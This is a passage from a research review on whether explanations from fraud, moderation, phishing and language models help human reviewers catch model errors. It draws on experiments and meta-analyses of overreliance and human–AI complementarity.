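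The retailer's analysts were more confident with real explanations, but they didn't make better decisions or escalate fewer cases. A firm that had only asked for their opinion would have concluded that the explanations worked. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules (people who let criminals move money through their accounts). Three analysts used it in live work for a month and said that its written narratives reduced the mental effort of sorting alerts. They may be right, but the retailer's results are a reason for caution, because its analysts also felt better informed without making better decisions.

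Ratings can also fail to reflect a real benefit. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people performed better with useful explanations but did not distinguish them from placebos in their survey answers.

### Why the score seemed to hurt accuracy, then help it

In the first experiment, the score lowered accuracy by 11 points. In the second, it raised accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2%, a statistically significant increase.

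The different fraud rates explain part of this. In the second experiment, the score barely affected how many frauds the analysts caught, but they rejected far fewer good orders. Good orders made up 85% of the sample, so this had a large effect on accuracy. If half the sample had been fraudulent, the same error rates would have raised accuracy by only about 4 points. At a fraud rate of 15%, the error rates from the first experiment would have lowered accuracy by about 5 points instead of 11.

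That still leaves a drop in one experiment and a rise in the other. Escalation may explain some of this difference, because analysts in the second experiment could pass on the orders they found hardest. Chance is another likely cause. The first experiment had only 200 orders at each of these two stages, and the orders were different each time, so one batch may have been harder.

The second experiment deserves more weight because it was larger and closer to the analysts' real work. But its gain in accuracy saved little money, because the analysts made fewer of the cheap mistakes, which cost 0.8 times the value of an order, and about the same number of expensive ones.

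### How far the results reach

The three analysts were the only available people who did this job for the retailer. The researchers checked whether one unusual analyst could have caused the results by fitting a model that allowed for differences between analysts and in order value. The estimates hardly changed, with the score saving 28 seconds and TreeSHAP adding 16. This makes the results more reliable for these three people, but it can't show how a team of thirty or a team of beginners would react.

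The stages always came in the same order, with the score second, so practice could account for some of the time saved with the score. Practice is a less likely cause of the slowdown with explanations, because it usually makes people faster. The confidence ratings are harder to interpret because they tended to rise as the experiment went on.

The time results also depend on the ten-minute penalty. A firm whose senior staff need only two minutes for an escalated order would save about 10 seconds per order instead of 28 by showing the score. TreeSHAP would then add about 11 seconds per order instead of 16.

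The analysts got no feedback on their decisions during the experiment, though they said in interviews that learning from feedback was an important part of their real job. With feedback, they might have learned over several months which explanations to trust.

Both experiments tested only lists of six inputs, at one retailer. The analysts suggested showing how the listed inputs related to past decisions, and using the explanations to rearrange the screen so that the relevant details stood out. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) describes an earlier trial of something like the first suggestion at a large Dutch bank. The system showed analysts similar past cases whose scores had similar explanations, and the analysts found it useful and easy to use.

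### Simulated analysts on the same orders

The explanations may have failed to help partly because they contained no new facts about the customer. A feature attribution is calculated from the order and the model, so it can only direct an analyst's attention to information already on the screen.

Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this with simulated analysts in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*. They trained random forests to detect fraud from what the human analysts had seen: the order details, the score and, in three of the four versions, an explanation. The ranges in the last column are 90% confidence intervals.

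| What was on the screen | Regret of the fraud model alone | Simulated analysts | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and score | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% (6.8–11.2) |
| With TreeSHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% (7.8–11.6) |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% (8.1–11.9) |
| With LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 11.6% (8.7–14.5) |

The simulated analysts did not do significantly better with any explanation than without one. (The figure of 9.2% for human analysts with the score alone differs slightly from the 8.9% in the original paper, possibly because the two teams prepared the data differently.)

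Analysts with LIME had the highest regret, but this may partly reflect the orders they reviewed. Each version used different orders, and the fraud model alone also did worst on those in the LIME group. Analysts with LIME reduced regret by 4.8 points compared with the model alone, more than in any other version. The intervals are too wide to say which explanation was best or worst.

Martin and colleagues also removed the order details and gave the simulated analysts only the score and the explanation. Regret barely changed with TreeInterpreter, from 7.1% to 7.2%, but rose from 10.3% to 15.2% with LIME. A short list could therefore save time by replacing most of the screen. Martin and colleagues did not test this with people, and it might be hard to accept in practice. Three analysts rated how much each input mattered, from 0 to 4. The inputs in the explanations averaged just over 2 for signs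 of fraud and only about 1.2 for signs that an order was legitimate.

### Moderators, security analysts and loan officers

An explanation can make professionals faster if it helps them find the parts of the material that matter. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, asked 25 Snapchat moderators to judge 2,400 posts each. A third of the posts came with no explanation, a third with the general rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with coloured labels marking the relevant words, such as the group under attack and the insult.

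The general rule made no difference to speed. The labels saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, which comes to about 18 minutes over 800 posts. Accuracy did not change. The labels resemble the second improvement the fraud analysts wanted, because they point to words the moderator has to read anyway.

Different moderators also saw the three versions in different orders, which avoids one weakness of the fraud experiments. However, the labels came from human annotators, and the researchers arranged for 80% of the explanations to be correct. The best available model was much less reliable, so moderators might save less time with model-generated labels. Moderators who saw the labels first were also more likely to slow down, perhaps because they were still getting used to unfamiliar posts.

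Showing a model's verdict can make experienced reviewers less careful. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft product that sorts emails reported as possible phishing (messages that try to steal passwords or money). Bono, who works for Microsoft, randomly assigned 167 professional security analysts to three groups. The first group worked without the product. The second received emails in an order the product had chosen, but didn't know this. The third also saw the product's verdict and a short reason for each email.

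Each analyst's queue included one malicious email that the product had supposedly judged harmless, with a plausible reason attached. Of the analysts who saw the verdict and reason, 46% missed the malicious email, compared with 17% of those who worked without the product. Researchers call accepting a model's wrong output overreliance. Overreliance did not increase significantly when the product wrongly called a harmless email malicious. The analysts spent longer on emails that really were malicious, and Bono concludes that they did not simply approve the product's warnings.

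He recommends closing emails without human review if the product labels them harmless, since analysts mostly agree with those labels. This saves a lot of time, but as in any cascade, nobody reviews the malicious emails that the product misses unless the firm checks a random sample.

Bono estimates that 83% of the productivity gain came from letting analysts skip those emails and 17% from showing them verdicts and reasons. No group saw a verdict without a reason, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The reason may have made the wrong verdict more convincing, or the analysts may have trusted the verdict and barely read the reason.

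The instructions people receive may matter as much as the information on their screens. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI system's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically.

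## When explanations help people catch a model's errors

An explanation can improve people's decisions overall even if they catch fewer of the model's errors. This happens when it persuades them to accept more of the model's advice and most of that advice is right. An experiment that reports only overall accuracy therefore can't show whether explanations help people notice mistakes.

### Higher accuracy, fewer errors caught

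Suppose a model recommends yes or no on each case and is right with probability a. A person sees the recommendation and makes the final decision. The accuracy of those decisions is

accuracy = a × C + (1 − a) × R

C is the share of the model's correct advice that the person accepts, and R is the share of its wrong advice that the person rejects. A low R means a lot of overreliance, and a low C means a lot of underreliance, which is rejecting correct advice.

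In the invented example below, the model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. Explanations raise C from 0.90 to 0.97 but lower R from 0.40 to 0.30.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 810 of 900 | 873 of 900 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 40 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Right decisions | 850 of 1,000 | 903 of 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 85% to 90.3%, although the reviewers catch ten fewer errors. Because the model is right nine times as often as it is wrong, a one-point rise in C makes up for a nine-point fall in R. A bank that employs reviewers to stop the model's mistakes would be less protected than before, but it might conclude from its accuracy figures that the explanations had worked.

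With the same numbers, accepting all the advice would give 90% accuracy, and reviewers improve on that only if they catch more errors than they create by rejecting good advice. Without explanations, they catch 40 errors and create 90. With explanations, they catch 30 and create 27, so they do slightly better than the model alone. Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and a model do better together than either does alone.

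When there are more than two possible answers, a person who rejects wrong advice still has to find the right answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of two people who sort images into 1,000 categories with help from a model that is right 10% of the time. Both can always tell when the model is wrong, but working alone, one is right 80% of the time and the other 50%. With the model's help, they reach 82% and 55%.

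Uncertain outcomes cause another problem, especially in lending. Suppose 100 applicants have identical records, the model recommends lending to all of them, and ten later default. The advice was wrong in those ten cases, but no reviewer could have identified them from the records. Fok therefore objects to judging reliance by how each case turned out, and prefers to ask whether the person relied on whichever was more likely to be right, their own judgment or the model's. This is a fairer way to judge a loan officer. Counting errors still works for comparing two versions of a screen on the same cases, because the unavoidable errors lower R equally for both.

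### A readable model and an odd apartment

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested directly interpretable models in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. Most had help from a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed amount and adds up the results. The researchers randomly chose whether each of these people had a model with two inputs or eight, and whether they saw its calculation or only the price it produced. Both models gave the same rounded price for all but one of the test apartments, so differences between the groups came mainly from what was on the screen.

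The two-input model added $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom, and ignored bedrooms. To test whether people would notice when the model went wrong, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The bathrooms added $1.05 million to its price, more than the floor area did. On average, people who saw this calculation corrected the price by less than people who saw only the result.

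The invented apartment had no true price, so this comparison measures only how far people moved away from the model's price. On a real apartment in the same test, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the calculation made larger errors than people who saw only the model's price, and people who had no model made the smallest errors. On ordinary apartments, the model helped a lot, though people would have done even better by copying its price. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, had similar results.

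These findings fit poorly with one of Rudin's arguments for readable models. She expects a judge who can read a model to see what it leaves out and allow for it. Here the model was a sum of only two inputs, so the omission was easy to see, but seeing the model made people less likely to allow for the omission. It helped them guess what price the model would give, but it did not make them better at noticing when the model was wrong.

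In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the price of every apartment before they learned they would have a model. They then saw its prices and could revise their own. This time, people who saw the calculation corrected the model's prices for the odd apartments as much as people who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that numbers on the screen distract people from the apartment, and that making an estimate first forces them to look at it.

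The fourth experiment tested this idea by warning half of the 800 participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the warning made larger corrections. Without the warning, people who saw the model's calculation again corrected the price by less than those who didn't. With it, there was no significant difference between the two groups, which supports the idea that the calculation had distracted people. But even with the warning, people who saw the calculation did no better than the others, so the improvement came from the warning about the apartment rather than from the explanation of the model.

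A payment firm could add a similar warning to its review screen, but it would need a program to detect unusual orders. In the experiment, the researchers knew which apartments were odd and showed the warning only for those. People would soon ignore the warnings if the program flagged many ordinary cases. The participants were also members of the public paid a flat fee, and a professional valuer would be more likely to notice a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment.

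### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Many studies have found that explanations raise accuracy, but usually with a model that is much better than the people using it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists several examples. In one, people trying to identify fake reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with a model, while the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that made people agree with this model more often would have improved their accuracy.

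To avoid this, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online and, after screening, kept about 100 for each version of each task. Some judged whether each of 50 beer reviews was positive or negative, some judged 50 book reviews, and some answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Everyone learned the right answer after each question and earned more for accuracy.

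The simplest version of the screen showed the model's answer and its confidence, the probability it gave to that answer. Other versions also highlighted the words that most supported the answer or, for the LSAT questions, showed a short written argument. Some also explained the second most likely answer.

On the beer reviews, people who saw only the model's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people working alone. People who also saw an explanation of the answer were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant difference. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

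The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation of the model's answer did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong, as in the invented example above. On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by 5% on the questions the model got wrong. Most people could spot the model's mistakes about books without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing these obvious mistakes taught them to rely on the model less. But the model got only eight reviews wrong in each set, so the difference could also depend on those particular reviews.

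The researchers' results also suggest why it was hard for explanations to improve on a confidence score. When they split each set of reviews at the median confidence, about 89%, seven of the model's eight errors were among the 25 less confident answers. People could therefore have accepted the other 25 answers and read only the doubtful reviews carefully, much as a payment firm does with a review band. An explanation could help only by exposing the eighth error or by helping people judge the doubtful reviews.

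Confidence is a less useful guide when a model makes many mistakes with high confidence, as the moderation models in Apple's study did when they reasoned before scoring. Even in this experiment, the researchers first had to correct the raw confidence figures, which were poorly calibrated.

In a sample of written comments, 138 participants said they had used the explanations, but only 17 mentioned using them to check the model's reasoning. Some used the highlighted words to read faster. People also preferred explanations written by a person to the model's own. On the beer reviews, 53% found the human-written explanations useful and 38% found the model's useful, but the human-written ones did not lead to significantly better decisions. The fraud analysts' confidence ratings were misleading in the same way.

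### Mazes with an answer that people can check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, give the clearest evidence that explanations can help people catch errors. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will just accept the answer.

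In five studies with 731 people, participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. Someone guessing at random would agree with wrong advice a quarter of the time, compared with half on a yes-or-no question, which makes overreliance easier to measure. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people in a pilot study. Some participants also saw the system's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

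The first study, with 340 people, used mazes of three sizes. In the largest, 50 squares wide, the highlighted path reduced overreliance, and accuracy rose too. The path made no clear difference in mazes 10 or 25 squares wide. In the smallest mazes, people could find the exit almost as easily as follow the path.

A second study replaced the highlighted path with written directions, such as "left, left, up, right, down". These contain the same information, but a reader has to trace each step on the maze. People who got written directions accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the path, and about as many as people who got no explanation.

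The researchers then made the errors even easier to see. In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. Each person saw only three wrong answers, so the total was 0 out of 45, and the true rate of accepting wrong answers could still be as high as about 6%. The result does show that people will reject a model's answer when the mistake is obvious.

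People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent, and the highlighted path still helped. In the last study, 76 people could give up some of their pay for help. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), they valued the help more in harder mazes and valued the highlighted path more than the written directions.

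Vasconcelos and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment by other researchers that used "cognitive forcing", such as making people wait before they see an explanation. The technique reduced overreliance, but people also accepted less of the correct advice. For a model that is right 90% of the time, each one-point fall in C cancels the benefit of catching nine more of every hundred errors. The highlighted path avoids this trade-off because it helps people tell right suggestions from wrong ones instead of making them more suspicious of both.

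The maze task strongly favours explanations because whenever the system was wrong, its explanation contained a visible mistake that people could recognise without special knowledge. A feature attribution for a payment has no equivalent of a path crossing a wall. It can describe the model perfectly and look reasonable even when the model is wrong. Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI that developers have few explanation methods that take much less work to check than the task itself, and that they may need to build some.

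### Whether the explanation has to prove the answer

Fok generalizes this idea, arguing that explanations lead to complementary performance only to the extent that they let a person verify the model's answer. Verifying an answer means finding out whether it is correct, not how the model reached it. By this standard, an explanation that misdescribes the model may be useful to a reviewer if it proves the answer, and even a perfectly faithful explanation may be useless if it doesn't help the reviewer check the answer.

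The paper compares this with a class of computing problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, a computer may need a very long time to work out whether the points in a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. Checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each link once.

The same kind of highlight can be enough to check a model's answer in one task but not in another. If a model answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted biography, the reader can accept the answer at once. If a model calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, because the last line may say that the film was terrible.

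Fok supports the claim with a table of 29 results from earlier studies.

| | Results | Complementary performance |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation lets people verify the answer | 5 | Yes, in all 5 |
| Explanation does not | 21 | No |
| Explanation does not | 3 | Yes, but also without the explanation |

The first fraud experiment and the apartment experiments are among the 21. The match between verification and success is perfect, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper sorted the explanations after the results were known, when it is easy to decide that an explanation that worked must have allowed verification. A better test would have people rate how easy each explanation is to check before anyone sees the results.

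The paper makes a testable prediction about a maze with three exits, where the question is which exit is nearest. Showing the shortest path to all three exits should help the reader check the recommendation, but showing only the path to the recommended exit should not, because the reader would still have to find the other two paths.

The maze studies support part of the claim and refine it. Written directions let people verify an answer in principle but didn't reduce overreliance, and neither did a highlighted path in mazes 25 squares wide. So checking an answer has to be much easier than solving the problem, not just possible. Fok accepts this by treating verification as a matter of degree and effort.

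Explanations may sometimes help people catch errors even when they don't let people verify the model's answer. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people seemed to catch more of the model's errors on book reviews when they saw highlighted words, even though such highlights can't prove that a review is negative. This doesn't refute the claim that verification is necessary, because that claim is about complementary performance.

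Fok recognises one way an explanation can help people catch a model's error. If a model diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to distrust the diagnosis. Such warnings are rare because models often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible. They can also mislead, since a model may give the right answer for a bad reason. A doctor who rejects that answer creates an error. Even a doctor who avoids this mistake has to make the diagnosis from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

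In scored decisions, reviewers can check some of the reasons they are given, but other reasons only describe the model. An analyst can look up whether "the card was reported stolen on 3 May", and that fact nearly settles the case. If the reason is "the new delivery address raised the score by 90", the analyst can confirm that the address is new, but this settles much less because many honest customers order to new addresses. Similarly, a loan officer can't verify in advance that a borrower will default, but can check whether the missed payments behind the score belong to the applicant. Explanations are therefore more likely to help reviewers catch wrong data than a model that gives too much weight to correct data.

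### Averages over many experiments

An experiment's results depend on its task and participants, so researchers also combine results in meta-analyses. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analysed 370 results from 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), drawing on 74 papers from January 2020 to June 2023. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' g, the difference in average performance between two groups divided by the typical spread of results within them. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

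People working with AI systems did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI system alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). Whether the system gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and more on which tasks people and AI systems do and how they divide the work.

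Their result is good evidence that explanations don't reliably improve overall performance, but much weaker evidence about whether they help people catch errors. If explanations helped people accept correct advice but also made them miss errors, as they did with beer reviews, the two effects could cancel out and leave an average near zero. The average could also combine a few explanations like the highlighted path with many like the written directions.

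The relative skill of the person and the AI system mattered much more. The two together did better than either alone when people were better than the system (g = 0.46), but worse than the system alone when it was better (g = −0.54). In one of the experiments, the system was right about whether hotel reviews were fake 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. People therefore introduced four more errors than they caught in every 100 reviews. When the task was identifying birds, the system was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%.

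Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the system. If so, a bank whose reviewers know little about fraud may gain more from training them than from improving the system's explanations.

### Learning from feedback

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reexamined all 74 papers and recorded whether participants were told the right answer after each case. Only 10 included this feedback. The typical study lasted one session, with 30 cases and no practice, which gave people little chance to learn when the model was reliable.

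The table compares how well people and AI systems perform together with how well the better of the two performs alone. The last column gives the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

| Studies | Results | Hedges' g | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
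| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

In studies with explanations, performance was better by about 0.60 when people also got feedback, but feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from experience whether to trust the model. For example, an analyst who sees twenty outcomes might discover that the model is usually wrong when its explanation cites a foreign internet address.

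This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Only 24 results combine explanations with feedback, and their range includes zero. No study measured the effect of feedback by giving it to only some participants, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Berger and colleagues say their results are correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

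The comparison also can't isolate the effect of explanations. In the beer-review experiment, people who got both explanations and feedback were right 88% of the time, more often than either people or the model alone. But people who got the same feedback and saw only the model's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, so the explanations didn't account for the improvement.

Feedback isn't always necessary either. In the maze studies, participants got feedback during training but not during the main test, and the highlighted path still reduced overreliance. They could see whether a path crossed a wall, so they didn't need to learn how reliable the system was.

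Fraud analysts and loan officers rarely get the quick, accurate feedback that makes learning easier, because disputes can arrive months later and refused cases usually have no known outcome. A firm could have its reviewers practise on old cases with known outcomes and show them the outcome after each one. Those cases would need to include enough of the model's errors for reviewers to learn to recognise them.

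### Generative AI and an automated meta-analysis

Most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis used older kinds of predictive model. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative AI. AI agents search for papers, decide which qualify and extract the results, so the researchers can update the analysis as new studies appear. The version of 26 October 2026 includes 1,955 results from 420 papers.

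As in 2024, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). But this time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002).

The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory and did not correct it for the number of comparisons, but the p-value is low enough that the finding would remain significant at the usual 5% level after a standard correction for 25 tests. A bigger problem is that studies with explanations may differ from the others in the task, the participants or the AI system. The researchers examined each characteristic separately, so they can't tell which produced the larger gains.

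Even if explanations caused the gains, people may not have caught more errors. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time alone and works with a system that is right 90% of the time. If the person goes from accepting most of the advice to accepting all of it, accuracy rises to 90%, 20 points above the person alone, but R in the formula falls to zero. The 2026 paper links explanations only to gains over people working alone, the comparison that persuasion can improve most easily. Many of its results also come from tasks such as writing, where performance may mean speed or creative quality and there may be no single piece of advice to accept or reject.

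The automated method could introduce errors. A second AI agent from a different developer rechecked 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of those made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full papers, and it found no incorrect averages, spreads or sample sizes in the papers it checked. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked samples themselves but describe their checks as small. Mistakes of this size probably wouldn't change the overall averages much, but correcting them wouldn't show how many of a model's errors people caught. The analysis would also need to record separately how often people accepted right and wrong advice, and many studies don't publish those figures.

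## Whether written reasons from language models help reviewers

A language model can turn a score or verdict into a paragraph of clear English. Most reviewers would find that easier to read than a list of attributions. But the paragraph is also an argument for the verdict, which may not help a reviewer whose job is to catch errors.

### What changes when the explanation is prose

Suppose a fraud model gives an order a high score. A feature attribution shows that the new delivery address raised the score by 90 and that two years of earlier orders lowered it by 35. A language model asked to explain the score might write, "The order is going to an address this customer has never used, which often means that someone has taken over the account."

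A reviewer can understand that sentence without knowing what 90 means. But it leaves out the earlier orders, which counted in the customer's favour, and adds a claim about stolen accounts that did not come from the fraud model. A program can check whether an attribution adds up to the score, but there is no equally simple test for the sentence.

The quality of the writing is a poor guide to whether the verdict is right, because a language model can write as smoothly about a wrong verdict as about a right one. A colleague defending a weak decision, by contrast, might hesitate or be vague, and a listener would notice.

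Prose can also take longer to read. At 240 words a minute, a 200-word rationale takes 50 seconds. The online retailer's fraud analysts spent about 38 to 53 seconds on a whole order, not counting escalations, so reading the rationale would roughly double that time unless it replaced something else on the screen.

### An experiment with 48 health projects

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed evidence, from a field experiment with MIT Solve, an organisation within the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds projects with a social purpose. MIT Solve's staff normally reject about half of all applications before outside judges see them.

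The researchers picked 48 of the 531 applications to a 2024 competition on access to health care. GPT-4 assessed each one against MIT Solve's five criteria. Three are mostly factual: whether the project has at least a prototype, addresses the competition's question and depends on technology. MIT Solve's screeners regard the other two as matters of judgement: whether the application is complete and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to deserve a judge's time.

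For each criterion, GPT-4 wrote about 200 words of reasons and then estimated the probability that the application met it. The system recommended passing an application only if all five estimates reached 75%. GPT-4 was also instructed to be strict, and it passed only 20 of the 48 applications.

The 228 screeners included 72 MIT Solve staff, judges and affiliates. Another 113 were business undergraduates, and 43 came from a programme for students and recent graduates who were the first in their families to attend college. Each person worked under two of three conditions, in random order:

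- no recommendation
- GPT-4's recommendation on each criterion
- the same recommendations with GPT-4's reasons

Every screener could read the full application and an AI-generated summary of it. The recommendations were identical in the last two conditions, so any difference between those conditions' results should come from the reasons. The table shows how often screeners passed an application.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No recommendation shown | Recommendation only | Recommendation and reasons |
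|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Reject on a matter of judgement | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

Recommendations without reasons already had a large effect. Adding reasons made a further difference only when GPT-4 rejected an application on a matter of judgement. In those cases, the reasons lowered the pass rate by another 11.5 percentage points (p = 0.006).

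One possible explanation is that screeners could check the factual claims. If GPT-4 wrote that a project had no prototype, they could look for one in the application. But no single fact could settle whether a project was worth a judge's time, so a well-written argument may have been more likely to persuade them.

The experiment wasn't designed to test that explanation, and the two kinds of criteria overlap. For example, it's easy to check whether an application is in English, but this falls under a criterion that the screeners call subjective. GPT-4 also rejected only 17 applications on matters of judgement and 11 on factual grounds, so a few unusual projects could have affected the result.

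The recommendations to reject affected MIT Solve's own staff and judges about as much as the students, so knowing the field did not protect people. Lane and colleagues suggest that questioning an AI system is a separate skill from knowing the subject. As evidence, they report that screeners who clicked the mouse more were less influenced by GPT-4's advice when it rejected an application on factual grounds and gave reasons.

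This evidence is weak because people chose how much to click, and those who already doubted the advice may have clicked more to find grounds to overrule it. But among screeners who saw the reasons, those who clicked more passed slightly fewer of these applications, so they did not overrule the advice more often.

### Following more advice without choosing better

The researchers had MIT Solve judges rate the 48 applications separately, six per judge, to find out whether the screeners chose well. If they did, the applications they passed should get higher ratings than the ones they rejected. The table shows the difference between the two average ratings.

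| Quality rated by judges | No recommendation | Recommendation only | Recommendation and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the competition | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

GPT-4's recommendations helped people choose better projects, but adding reasons did not clearly help further. With reasons, the gap was smaller on three qualities and slightly larger on one. The working paper concludes that screeners did best with recommendations alone, but these differences are small compared with their margins of error. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), claims more cautiously that reasons did not improve quality over recommendations alone, even though people followed the advice more.

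Screeners who saw the reasons took about 2 seconds less per application than those who saw no recommendation, though the true difference could be anywhere from 10 seconds less to 6 seconds more. The screen also showed a countdown of two and a half minutes, which limited how much their times could differ.

Five rationales of 200 words each would take more than four minutes to read, longer than the whole countdown, so the screeners must have skipped or skimmed some of the text. Any time they spent on the rationales probably reduced their time with the application, the only place they could have found evidence that GPT-4 was wrong.

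### Wrong rejections

The press covered a newer version of the study in August and September 2026. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes its finding that written reasons led to "substantially increasing false negatives". A false negative here is a project that a screener rejected but an expert panel thought should go forward.

Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's article about the same version, reports that the panel had four experts. Unlike Wright's account, it mentions that the reasons also reduced false positives. Screeners with reasons passed fewer projects that the panel would have rejected, as well as fewer that it would have advanced. They were harsher, and the newer version found no overall improvement in their decisions.

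Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, quantified the harm in ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. He said that when GPT-4 recommended rejecting projects that experts rated highly, screeners overrode the recommendation 80% of the time if it came without reasons, but only 40% of the time if it came with them. In the formula from the previous section, this halves R, the share of wrong advice that people reject.

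That is a much bigger effect than the 11.5 points in the working paper, but both figures could be right. Ayoubi was talking only about good projects, and a 40-point fall on about five of the 17 applications would account for the whole 11.5-point average. But an effect measured on so few projects could easily be much larger or smaller with different ones. His figures are also round numbers from a conversation, and the 2025 working paper doesn't include them.

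Two details in the coverage are misleading. Both articles call the 228 screeners experienced, although more than two-thirds were students or recent graduates. Okoone also reports that the screeners accepted GPT-4's recommendations 67% of the time, but that average includes those who never saw a recommendation and agreed with GPT-4 by coincidence. Agreement was 54% without recommendations, 73% with recommendations alone, and 75% with both recommendations and reasons.

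"Wrong" in this experiment also means only that a screener disagreed with a panel's opinion, and nobody yet knew which projects would improve anyone's health. Fraud reviewers work with firmer facts, because an order eventually turns out to be fraudulent or not.

### Whether harsher reviewers would suit a payment firm

According to Okoone, the researchers suggest that written reasons could be more useful in fraud detection and compliance, where a firm may want its staff to be cautious. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that rejecting a good order costs the online retailer 0.8 times the order's value, while approving a fraudulent one costs 3 times its value.

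Suppose written reasons lead analysts to reject 100 more orders, each worth $100. If 40 of them are fraudulent, the firm avoids $12,000 in fraud losses and loses $4,800 by turning away good customers. If only 10 are fraudulent, it avoids $3,000 and loses $7,200. The firm breaks even at a fraud rate of about 21%, the same as for a single order.

Firms pay reviewers to tell which of the model's doubtful cases are really fraudulent, so written reasons are worth the time they take to read only if they help reviewers do this better. A firm that only wants more rejections doesn't need reviewers to read anything, because it can lower the score at which its system rejects orders automatically.

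### Medical advice with explanations

Medical experiments raise the same concern. *AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reports one in which 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnoses with advice from an AI system and had a financial incentive to be accurate. Explanations raised their accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong.

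If the advice were right 90% of the time, those effects would raise overall accuracy by about 3.4 points, but people would catch fewer errors, as in the previous section's invented example. The average gain would disappear only if the advice were right about 52% of the time. The experiment compares advice with and without an explanation, so it can't show whether prose is more persuasive than other forms of explanation.

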